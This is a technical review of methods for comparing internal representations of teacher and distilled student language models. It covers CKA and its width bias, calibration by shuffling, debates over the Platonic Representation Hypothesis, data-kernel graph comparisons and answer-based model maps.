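| Isometry: rotation or reflection, shift | all distances | Procrustes distance |

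RSA with Euclidean distance and information imbalance also belong in the middle row, since both use only the order of distances.

The architecture limits the choice of group. If it allows a change to the internal vectors that leaves every output the same, then a claim about the model, rather than about one particular set of weights, must still hold after that change. Yao and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement. Which changes are allowed depends on where in the network the vectors are read. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, compares a query vector with key vectors by dot products. In the basic design, applying any invertible map to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys leaves every dot product the same. Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which allows fewer maps but still lets different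 pairs of coordinates be scaled separately. Distances and angles between keys therefore depend partly on differences in the weights that have no effect on the output. So does a CKA score for two models' keys, although CKA may be a sensible choice for their hidden states.

A claim that two models have the same representation should also specify the inputs, since the models may agree on one dataset and disagree on another. Yao and colleagues apply both points to Huh and colleagues' claim that models are converging on one representation. If "the same" allows any invertible linear map, convergence becomes almost trivial once the models' width reaches the number of inputs in the dataset. If it allows only isometries, models with different widths and training objectives will generally not count as the same. Whether models are converging therefore depends on which maps between these extremes are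 allowed, a choice that is implicit in the measures used in the published tests.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model's weights is a fact about that model, but they argue that it is specific to one training run, and that anyone making a broader claim must show that it holds across runs with different random seeds. In distillation, for example, a developer choosing between two finished students need only compare their weights, while a researcher who claims that one training method produces more teacher-like students than another needs several students from each method.

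### Choosing for a distilled student

For the hidden states that pass from layer to layer, the architecture partly determines which measure to use. The measure should ignore rotation, which rules out RSA with correlation distance in an RMSNorm model. It should usually ignore overall scale as well. If every layer normalises the hidden states before using them, multiplying everything the layers add to them by the same constant barely changes the model's outputs, but it would change an unscaled Procrustes distance. CKA, scaled Procrustes, neighbour overlap and RSA with Euclidean distance all ignore both rotation and overall scale.

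The architecture does not require a similarity measure to ignore invertible linear maps of the hidden states, because stretching one direction changes the length that the normalisation divides by. Choosing CCA or regression therefore means testing only whether a linear function could recover the same information from both models, however prominent that information is in each. These methods suit someone who wants to know whether linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, will find the same properties in a student as in its teacher, but they need many more inputs than dimensions.

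A stricter, coordinate-by-coordinate comparison can make sense when a student model started from its teacher's weights. DistilGPT-2, for example, may have kept some of the axes it inherited from GPT-2. The comparison would not be meaningful for a student that started from random weights.

If the teacher uses more dimensions than a narrower student has, the student must also lose some of the teacher's structure. A symmetric score combines this loss with any real reorganisation in one number. Reporting the information imbalance in both directions alongside that score helps separate the two. A low value from teacher to student and a high value from student to teacher suggest that the student is a coarser version of the teacher, while two high values suggest a different arrangement.

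For a narrower student trained from scratch, a reasonable default is to use linear CKA and neighbour overlap at two or three values of $k$, on inputs like those the student will process in use. If the two measures rank the candidate students differently, as they do with the nine inputs, the developer has to decide whether broad structure or fine distinctions matter more for the job, because adding another measure won't resolve that choice.

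## How model width and depth distort similarity scores

CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, but it still depends on how wide the two models are. A developer who compares a teacher with students of several sizes may find that the largest student scores highest. That student may be the most like its teacher, or CKA may give higher scores to larger models. To tell which, we need to know what score two unrelated models of the same sizes would get.

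### The case for convergence

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al.) gives a serious reason to expect the largest student model to have the highest similarity score. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images) are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

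As part of their evidence, Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks were more alike, as measured by neighbour overlap with $k=10$ on 1,000 photographs. They also ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, and compared the neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

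*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains the role of size with the Capacity Hypothesis. If one representation is best for a broad set of tasks, larger models are more likely to be able to express something close to it, so their representations should end up similar. The paper also predicts that a model's capacity limits how closely it can align with a richer one. This suggests that a distilled student of width 2,048 should come closer to its teacher than a student of width 1,024. A similarity measure that favours wide models would produce the same ranking even if this prediction were false.

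### Chance agreement grows with width

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined how much of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. They start with two unrelated representations of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, in which every column has variance 1 and the columns are uncorrelated. The cross-covariance matrix $\tilde C = X^\top Y/(n-1)$, computed from centred columns, has one entry for each pairing of a teacher column with a student column. With unlimited inputs every entry would be zero. With $n$ inputs the entries scatter around zero, and each has an expected square of $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ of them, so

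$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}$$

Apart from a factor that cancels, this is the numerator of linear CKA. Doubling the student's width doubles it, while the denominator grows less than in proportion. For independent Gaussian data, where every number in both tables is a separate draw from a normal distribution, the ratio works out at about

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_x\,d_y}{(n+d_x)(n+d_y)}}$$

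The table shows this formula's results for a teacher of width 4,096 and two students, all three filled with random numbers. The figures are illustrative calculations made for this report, not measurements of real models.

| Number of inputs | Chance CKA, student of width 1,024 | Chance CKA, student of width 2,048 | Chance neighbour overlap, $k=10$, either student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.010 |
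| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

With 1,000 passages, the wider student appears closer to the teacher by 0.09, although neither student is related to the teacher. Someone who expected unrelated models to score about zero would also mistake 0.64 for substantial agreement.

Real hidden states are less extreme, because a few directions often account for most of their variation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact result that covers this case. If we keep both representations as they are and only shuffle which teacher row goes with which student row, CKA averages

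$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a model's principal components. The participation ratio PR measures the effective dimension, or roughly how many directions carry the variation. It equals 50 if 50 directions share the variation equally, and about 1.2 if one direction has variance 100 and ten others have variance 1. Two models with participation ratios of 20 would have a chance CKA of only 0.02 on 1,000 inputs, however wide they were. Width therefore matters only so far as a model spreads its variation over the extra dimensions, and two students of equal width can have different chance levels.

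This also means that noise can raise CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, a 2026 study of how language models represent the text they produce, found that adding random noise to the representations increased their uncorrected CKA, as did shuffling the inputs. A student model that blurred its teacher's distinctions with noise could likewise raise its CKA by a few points.

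Related models also get inflated scores. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two representations share a fixed part of their signal, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays constant, whatever the true CKA. This happens because random vectors in a very wide space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so both Gram matrices come to resemble the identity matrix. In their setup, two models with a true CKA of 0.25 would score roughly 0.63 on 1,000 inputs if both were 1,024 wide, and 0.85 if both were 4,096 wide (again an illustrative calculation).

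Procrustes similarity has the same weakness because it also depends on every pair of inputs. RSA does not have this weakness, and its chance level stayed near zero at every width in Gröger and colleagues' simulations.

Neighbour overlap has a small chance level that doesn't depend on width at all. If the models are unrelated, an input's $k$ neighbours in the student are a random choice from the other $n-1$ inputs. Each of its $k$ neighbours in the teacher has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among them, so the two sets share $k^2/(n-1)$ inputs on average. Dividing by $k$ gives

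$$\mathbb{E}[m_k]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

The researcher chooses both $k$ and $n$, and can keep them the same for every student.

### Debiased CKA

Much of CKA's chance agreement comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. A diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's vector with itself, which is large in any model, so the diagonals agree whether or not the models do. Debiased CKA sets them to zero. With $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ for the Gram matrices after this change and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it replaces the numerator of CKA with

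$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

and divides by $\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The last two terms in the brackets do the work of centring. The score can fall slightly below zero. Shi and colleagues show that its average over all shuffles is exactly zero for any two representations, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2/n$, or 0.0014 with 1,000 inputs.

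Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe recommend the correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), where they compared image networks with recordings of brain activity. Ordinary CKA barely changed when they shuffled the data, and it wrongly made several layers of a network seem to match the brain about equally well. They conclude that uncorrected CKA is unreliable whenever a table has more columns than rows, as the table for a 4,096-wide teacher does with 1,000 passages.

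*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual correction accounts for the bias from sampling a limited number of inputs but not the bias from sampling a limited number of neurons. The remaining bias matters in neuroscience, where an experiment records only some of the neurons in a brain region. It should matter much less for language models, because researchers can record every dimension of a hidden state.

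### Searching for the best pair of layers

Many studies compare every student layer with every teacher layer and report only the highest score. Huh and colleagues did this when they compared images and captions. With a 32-layer teacher, a 16-layer student gives 512 pairs and a 32-layer student gives 1,024, so the deeper student has more chances of matching well by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues bound the effect. If the chance scores for $M$ pairs of layers have mean $\mu$ and scatter around it with a spread of about $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

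$$\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. The bound grows slowly. Going from 512 pairs to 1,024 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 5 per cent, so luck alone gives the deeper student little advantage.

Differences between layers are likely to matter more. Some layers have a higher effective dimension than others, which gives them a higher CKA by chance, so a search for the highest score tends to select them. Deeper models are also usually wider, which raises the chance level of every pair in the search. Debiased CKA avoids most of this problem because its chance level is zero at every layer. With 1,000 inputs, the highest debiased score from 1,024 comparisons between unrelated layers should still be below 0.01 if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

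### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of the student's embedding matrix, so that the teacher's vector for one passage now sits beside the student's vector for another, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
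3. Put all the scores in order, including the real one, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling preserves each model's width, its effective dimension, and the distances between its own vectors. It destroys only the correspondence between the models, so the shuffled scores are those the measure gives to two unrelated models with these properties. The procedure takes little compute for CKA because the Gram matrices need computing only once. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

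Calibrating scores against chance can reverse a ranking. Suppose a student of width 1,024 has a raw CKA of 0.76 with its teacher and a student of width 2,048 has 0.80. If their thresholds are 0.64 and 0.74 respectively, the narrower student exceeds its threshold by 0.12 and the wider one by only 0.06. The scores are invented, but the thresholds are close to the chance levels for random data with 1,000 inputs.

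| | Raw CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of width 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Student of width 2,048 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The wider student has the higher raw score, but the narrower one is further above chance.

A best-layer score is the highest score among all pairs of layers, so its threshold has to come from repeating the same search on shuffled data. For each repetition, researchers apply one shuffle to all the student's layers, which preserves the relations between layers of the same model. They then recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result doesn't solve the problem, because the search can still select a pair that scored high by chance.

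The method assumes that any input could swap places with any other. This assumption fails if researchers treat each token position as an input, because positions from the same passage resemble one another. In that case, they should shuffle whole passages rather than individual positions, or the threshold may be too low.

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths from 128 to 2,048. When the representations were unrelated, raw CKA rose with width, calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the method produced false matches at most 5 per cent of the time, as intended. Detection improved quickly as they added a shared signal. The scores followed the same pattern with width when they fed the same inputs to two unrelated random networks, so shared inputs alone don't produce a calibrated match. To test depth, they built models of 2 to 128 layers out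 of random numbers. The best raw score rose with depth, while the calibrated one remained stable.

The width effect also appears in trained models, not only in random numbers. In a comparison of vision models of different widths within two families, using 1,024 images, wider pairs of models had higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.88.

### The convergence trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and captions. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs, and used 1,024 inputs and the best pair of layers. They calculated how strongly each measure's scores correlated with the language model's capability.

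| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased (debiased) CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from 48 of the pairs, because shuffling takes a lot of compute for that measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence in overall geometry was largely an effect of width and depth, while the convergence in neighbourhoods is real. Their revised claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are near each other, but not in how near they are. A version of CKA that responds only to the distances between very close inputs showed no similarity beyond chance for most pairs.

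The table supports a weaker conclusion than this in some respects. A correlation of 0.45 is much lower than 0.86, but it isn't zero. It is also unsurprising that the trend in neighbour overlap survived calibration, because the width objection never applied to it. The chance level of neighbour overlap is the same for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts nearly the same amount from every score and rescales them all alike, which leaves the correlation almost unchanged.

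Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. The highest raw score and the highest chance threshold can come from different pairs of layers. Suppose the best-scoring pair has a raw score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.30, but another pair has a threshold of 0.74. The threshold for the maximum score will then be about 0.74, which gives a calibrated score of 0.23. Calibrating the best-scoring pair alone would have given 0.71, but without correcting for the search across pairs of layers.

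For the LLaMA family, calibrating the best-layer CKA turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from features of the individual models, without measuring how well they matched. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of the model, calibration did not change the trend's sign. They therefore consider it an open question whether overall geometry converges.

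Their argument does not easily explain why the reported correlation for unbiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, and with 1,024 inputs its shuffled scores should barely scatter, so calibration should change little. Until someone resolves this, the loss of the CKA trend is weak evidence that large models differ in their overall geometry. The evidence that width inflates raw CKA is much stronger, because it comes from proofs and simulations as well as real models.

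### Structure or distance

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores the actual distances. A follow-up paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), investigates which of these differences explains why the trend in neighbour overlap survived. To separate the two, it uses a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. This measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. With $n$ inputs the tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

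On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap also increased with capability after calibration, and it ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. They scaled each model's distances to a common range and gave each shared link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y\rvert}{t}\right)$$

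where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the scaled lengths of the link in the two models, and a smaller $t$ is stricter. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one model keeps 91 per cent of its weight at $t=1$, 39 per cent at $t=0.1$ and almost nothing at $t=0.01$. The average neighbour score fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value at these settings, and the tree score to 83, 35 and 6 per cent. Some fall is inevitable, because the weights can only reduce a score. The more informative result is that the trend with capability flattened too, for both measures. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole dataset, and much less on distances.

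The claim about the whole dataset is doubtful. As Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the model pairs they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with $k=1$. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size for those links.

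How local the measure is also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent, which may include passages that share only a broad topic. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept $k=10$ while enlarging the set of images and captions to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they let $k$ grow with the dataset. It remained much higher, at 0.35 to 0.62, for pairs of models that took the same kind of input, including two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA. A comparison of students should therefore report the number of inputs as well as $k$.

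Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models than those in the original study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, their agreement with vision models levelled off as capability increased. A more capable student may therefore not keep getting closer to its teacher.

### Beating chance is a low bar

None of these convergence studies compares a teacher with its distilled student, and their main evidence comes from pairs of one vision model and one language model. The proofs about chance levels apply to any two tables of vectors, so they also apply to distillation. The trends with capability may not carry over, because a student and teacher process the same text and training has made their outputs more alike. The distances between their representations of different inputs may therefore match in cases where those of a vision model and a language model differ.

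A calibrated score above zero shows only that the two models' representations of the same inputs are related, which could be because both learned from similar text. All 204 pairs of vision and language models beat chance at the 5 per cent level on both CKA and neighbour overlap, although none of the language models had learned from any of the vision models. We should therefore expect nearly any competent student to beat chance against nearly any competent teacher. To show that distillation made the student resemble its own teacher, researchers also need a control like Stanton and colleagues' second student, which learned from a different teacher.

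## Comparing models through nearest-neighbour graphs of a shared dataset

*Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels* (Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe, 2023) proposed a method that gives a separate result for every input. The results can therefore show which passages a student represents differently from its teacher, which a single similarity score can't do. The method starts from the same lists of nearest neighbours as the overlap score but treats them as a graph, and it can place several models on one map.

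### The data kernel

Let $Y$ be a model's embedding matrix for a shared dataset of $N$ inputs. The model's data kernel is

$$A=\mathrm{TOP}_k(YY^\top)$$

The function $\mathrm{TOP}_k$ replaces the $k$ largest off-diagonal entries in each row of the Gram matrix with 1 and all other entries with 0. Row $i$ of the resulting matrix $A$ marks the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$, so $A$ describes a graph in which every input links to its neighbours. Like the Gram matrix, $A$ has the same size whatever the model's width, and rotating the representations does not change it.

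One passage can be a neighbour of another without the reverse being true, so Duderstadt and colleagues make each model's table of neighbours symmetric before comparing models. "Nearest" means having the largest dot product, so a passage with an unusually long vector can be among the neighbours of almost every other passage. Scaling all the vectors to unit length first prevents this.

### Treating the graph as random

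Two graphs will nearly always differ somewhat. To set a standard for how much difference to expect, the method treats each graph as a sample from a random dot product graph. In this model, every input $i$ has an unobserved vector $z_i$, called its latent position, and inputs $i$ and $j$ are linked with probability $\langle z_i,z_j\rangle$, independently of the other links. For example, inputs with latent positions $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.7, 0.4)$ are linked with probability 0.64, while the first input and a third at $(0.1, 0.9)$ are linked with probability 0.26.

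Adjacency spectral embedding estimates the latent positions from a graph. It takes the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $A$ and multiplies each corresponding eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. These scaled eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix whose row $i$ is the estimate $\hat z_i$. Rotating all the positions together leaves every dot product the same, so a graph determines them only up to a rotation.

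Treating the graph as random is a simplification. A trained model gives the same neighbours every time it processes the same inputs, so its data kernel isn't literally random. The links also can't be fully independent, because every input starts with exactly $k$ of them. The method's p-values depend on how well the random graph model describes the ways a real graph might vary.

### Placing two graphs in one space

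If researchers embed the teacher's graph and the student's graph separately, each set of positions comes with its own arbitrary rotation. The omnibus embedding avoids this by joining the two graphs in one table of twice the size:

$$O=\begin{pmatrix}A^{(1)} & \tfrac12\big(A^{(1)}+A^{(2)}\big)\\[2pt] \tfrac12\big(A^{(1)}+A^{(2)}\big) & A^{(2)}\end{pmatrix}$$

The spectral embedding of $O$ has $2N$ rows. The first $N$ rows give the inputs' positions in the first model, and the rest give their positions in the second, all on the same axes. The distance $d_i=\lVert\hat z_i^{(1)}-\hat z_i^{(2)}\rVert$ is how far input $i$ moves from one model to the other.

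The eigenvector equations for $O$ show what makes an input move. Subtracting the equations for the two halves gives

$$\hat z_i^{(1)}-\hat z_i^{(2)}=\sum_j\big(A^{(1)}_{ij}-A^{(2)}_{ij}\big)\,\bar z_j\,\Lambda^{-1}$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the average of input $j$'s two positions and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the chosen eigenvalues, assumed positive. An input with the same links in both models doesn't move at all. If it loses one neighbour and gains another from the same part of the graph, the two terms nearly cancel and it moves only a little. If the new neighbour comes from a distant part, it moves further. Neighbour overlap counts both replacements as equal losses, so the graph method adds information about how different the new neighbours are.

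When both graphs come from the same random dot product graph, every $d_i$ tends to zero as the dataset grows, so a large distance is a sign that the two models represent that input differently. *Asymptotically perfect seeded graph matching without edge correlation (and applications to inference)* (2025) points out that joint embedding has a drawback, since aligning the graphs this way often adds correlation between them.

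### A p-value for each input

To decide how large a distance is too large, Duderstadt and colleagues use a bootstrap, which generates artificial data from a fitted model:

1. Estimate the latent positions from the first model's graph.
2. Draw a new random graph from those positions.
3. Place the original graph and the new one in a joint space with the omnibus embedding, and record how far each input moves.
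4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, which gives every input its own range of distances under the hypothesis that nothing has changed.
5. Embed the two real graphs together. An input's p-value is the share of its artificial distances that exceed the real one.

With 1,000 artificial graphs, an input whose real distance exceeds 990 of its artificial ones has a p-value of 0.01. In distillation, the teacher would naturally be the first model. A developer would also need to allow for the number of tests, because with 10,000 passages and a threshold of 0.05, about 500 would count as changed by chance even if the student's graph followed the teacher's model exactly.

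Duderstadt and colleagues checked that the p-values are uniform when the null hypothesis is true, as a valid test requires. This supports the test for graphs that follow the fitted model, but real graphs may not. Dilworth, Davis and Lawson (2024), in *Valid Bootstraps for Network Embeddings with Applications to Network Visualisation*, tested several ways of resampling a network by checking whether the copies were statistically distinguishable from the original. Copies drawn from spectral estimates of the latent positions, as in step 2, were distinguishable from the original for a network of contacts among 242 people at a French primary school. Resampling worked better when they estimated each person's link probabilities by averaging the links of that person's nearest neighbours in the embedding. Their networks were small and recorded social contacts, so the same problem may not arise with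 data kernels, but it is a reason to treat individual p-values with caution.

The bootstrap also takes a lot of computation, because each repetition requires a spectral decomposition of the omnibus matrix. For a dataset of 10,000 passages, this matrix is 20,000 by 20,000.

### BERT with and without plants

The first experiment used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words masked out of a text. Duderstadt and colleagues trained two copies from random weights on DBPedia14, a collection of encyclopedia-style entries with 40,000 training documents in each of 14 classes. One copy was a baseline, and the other was trained without the documents about plants. Both trained for three passes over their data and reached similar final losses.

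Duderstadt and colleagues appear to have swapped the two models in their published description, which lists the baseline as trained on every class except plants. They write that they reduced the baseline's training set evenly across classes so that both models trained on the same amount of text. That makes sense only if the baseline had all 14 classes and the other model had 13, so that they had to remove about one document in 14 from the baseline's set. Their conclusions also refer to what the baseline learned from plant articles.

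They then built data kernels with $k=64$ from 10,000 randomly chosen evaluation documents, representing each document by the average of its hidden states. Plant documents had lower p-values than other classes, so the test located the change without information about which class was missing. Documents about animals and natural places also had lower p-values than the remaining classes. Duderstadt and colleagues conclude that the baseline had used information from plant articles to represent these related subjects.

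A second possible explanation is that the animal documents moved only because the plant documents did. An animal document's position depends on its links, some of which may lead to plant documents. If the plant documents move, the animal document loses those links and moves too, even if the model represents all the animal documents exactly as before. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rebuilding the graphs without any plant documents and checking whether the animal documents still move.

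The two copies of BERT would also have differed somewhat if they had trained on identical data from different random weights. Such differences shouldn't affect plants more than other classes, so the comparison between classes is fairly convincing. But a low p-value for a single document could be due to the random starting weights. A second baseline with a different random seed would show how often this happens.

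### From pairs of models to a map

To compare whole models, Duderstadt and colleagues combine the movements of all the inputs into one distance:

$$D_{m,m'}=\big\lVert \hat Z^{(m)}-\hat Z^{(m')}\big\rVert_S$$

The matrices contain the two models' positions for every input, and the spectral norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_S$ of their difference is the largest singular value of that difference. Computing the distance for every pair of $M$ models gives an $M$ by $M$ table.

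Classical multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map. It squares the distances and centres the rows and columns,

$$B=-\tfrac12\,J D^{\circ2} J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac1M\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

where $D^{\circ2}$ is the table with every entry squared. The leading eigenvectors of $B$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the models' coordinates. If a teacher is 3 units from student A and 4 from student B, and the students are 5 units apart, the map is a right-angled triangle that reproduces all three distances. With more models, a flat map usually only approximates the table. Its orientation has no meaning.

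Duderstadt and colleagues tested the map on seven BERT models trained on different amounts of text about educational institutions, artists and plants. Three models trained on only one of these classes, three on equal amounts of two, and one on equal amounts of all three. Each model also trained on the other 11 classes, in amounts that kept the total text constant. The training mixtures form a triangle, with the single-class models at the corners. After rotation and scaling, the map computed from the data kernels looked much like that triangle, although the method had no information about the mixtures.

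They then took the model trained on all the educational institution documents as a landmark and compared each model's map distance from it with two other measurements. For the first, they trained a linear classifier on each model's document vectors and measured how often its predictions matched those of the landmark's classifier. The second was pseudo-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts masked words, on 1,000 documents about educational institutions. Models nearer the landmark had lower pseudo-perplexity, and their classifiers agreed more with the landmark's. A linear fit on map distance explained more than 80 per cent of the variance in each measurement ($R^2>0.8$).

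These relationships are strong, but they come from only seven models, whose training data had only four different shares of educational institution documents. Changing the mixture was bound to affect both the hidden states and performance. The experiment shows that the map can recover a difference in training data that also affects performance, but not that map distance would predict performance among models that differ for other reasons, such as width or training method.

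### How the method would rank students

To find which of several students is closest to the teacher, a developer can run all the models on the same inputs, build every data kernel with the same $k$, and pair each student's graph with the teacher's in an omnibus matrix. The closest student is the one with the smallest distance $D$ to the teacher. This ranking needs no bootstrap and no map, since the map only approximates distances that the developer already has. The developer can then use the per-input test to find the passages on which the chosen student differs most from the teacher.

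The spectral norm measures movement along a single direction, so very different changes can give the same distance. Suppose one student moves all 10,000 inputs by 0.1 in random directions in a ten-dimensional space, while another moves only 1,000 inputs by 0.1, all in the same direction. Both have a distance of about 3.2. The second student may have reorganised only one topic, which could be harmless or serious depending on the topic. Measuring how far each input moves would distinguish the two cases.

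The developer also has to choose which layers to compare. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, studied nearest neighbours in 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,048 web texts. They used neighbour overlap with $k=10$ rather than the data-kernel test, and treated the models as independently trained. Layers matched best at similar relative depths. Between the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, but many of the larger model's middle layers corresponded to few in the smaller one. A fixed rule such as "halfway up both models" might therefore miss the best match for a student model with few layers.

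One of their examples shows how much the layer matters. When the text was an advertisement for a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, many of which ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama had none of the same neighbours as layer 10, and shared six of its ten with layer 40 of Gemma. A student could therefore be close to its teacher at one layer because both respond to a superficial feature of web pages.

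Duderstadt and colleagues suggest using the map to choose a model under a limit such as a compute budget. They describe this as projecting a model known to be good onto the part of the map that meets the limit. For distillation, this means discarding the students that exceed the budget and taking the remaining one nearest the teacher. The proposal is sensible, but they didn't test it. All their models were BERTs of one architecture that differed in their training data, and none was a distilled student. They acknowledge that such controlled experiments give limited evidence about how the method would work elsewhere. The definition of the data kernel allows its use across widths, but it is an open question whether the nearest student on the map would also be the best substitute for its teacher.

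### A map made from answers

Many commercial models return text but not hidden states. For these, researchers developed the data kernel perspective space, which compares models through their answers. Each of $n$ models answers the same $m$ queries $r$ times, and a separate embedding model turns every answer into a vector. Let $\bar X_i$ be the table whose row $j$ is the average vector of model $i$'s answers to query $j$. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, define the distance between two models as

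$$D_{ii'}=\frac1m\,\lVert\bar X_i-\bar X_{i'}\rVert_F$$

and use multidimensional scaling to turn the distances into a map. Despite the name, this version has no neighbour graph and no omnibus embedding. It doesn't need them, because one embedding model produces all the vectors and the columns therefore mean the same thing for every model being compared.

Acharyya and colleagues prove that the estimated map is consistent, meaning that for a fixed set of models and queries, its distances approach those on the map of the models' true average answers as the number of replies per query grows. The proof shows this only for a subsequence of the growing samples. The result extends to growing sets of queries and models if the average variability of the answers grows more slowly than the number of replies and the distances between models approach fixed values. The first condition is easy to meet in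 practice because answers have a maximum length, which bounds their variability.

Consistency alone doesn't determine how many replies are enough. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, bound the error for finite samples. Their guarantee holds as the collection grows if the number of replies per query increases faster than the square of the number of models. This condition is sufficient, but real collections may need fewer replies. A model that always gives the same answer to the same query needs only one reply.

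The guarantee also covers only average answers. If one model always gives a neutral answer and another alternates between two opposite ones, their average vectors could be almost the same, and the map would put them close together. The choice of queries also matters. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) trained 50 variants of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The training data for half of them included questions about politics, which stood in for sensitive data. Ten queries about politics identified these variants about as well as 50 queries on unrelated subjects.

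More recent work applies answer maps to large collections of models of different sizes, mainly to predict benchmark scores. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, used up to 95 models from the HELM-Lite leaderboard and predicted each model's score from models outside its family. On a medical exam with 1,000 questions, using the map to predict a score from answers to four questions gave an average error of 0.097, compared with 0.177 for using the average mark on the same four answers. With 64 questions, the map's advantage almost disappeared, with errors of 0.039 and 0.043.

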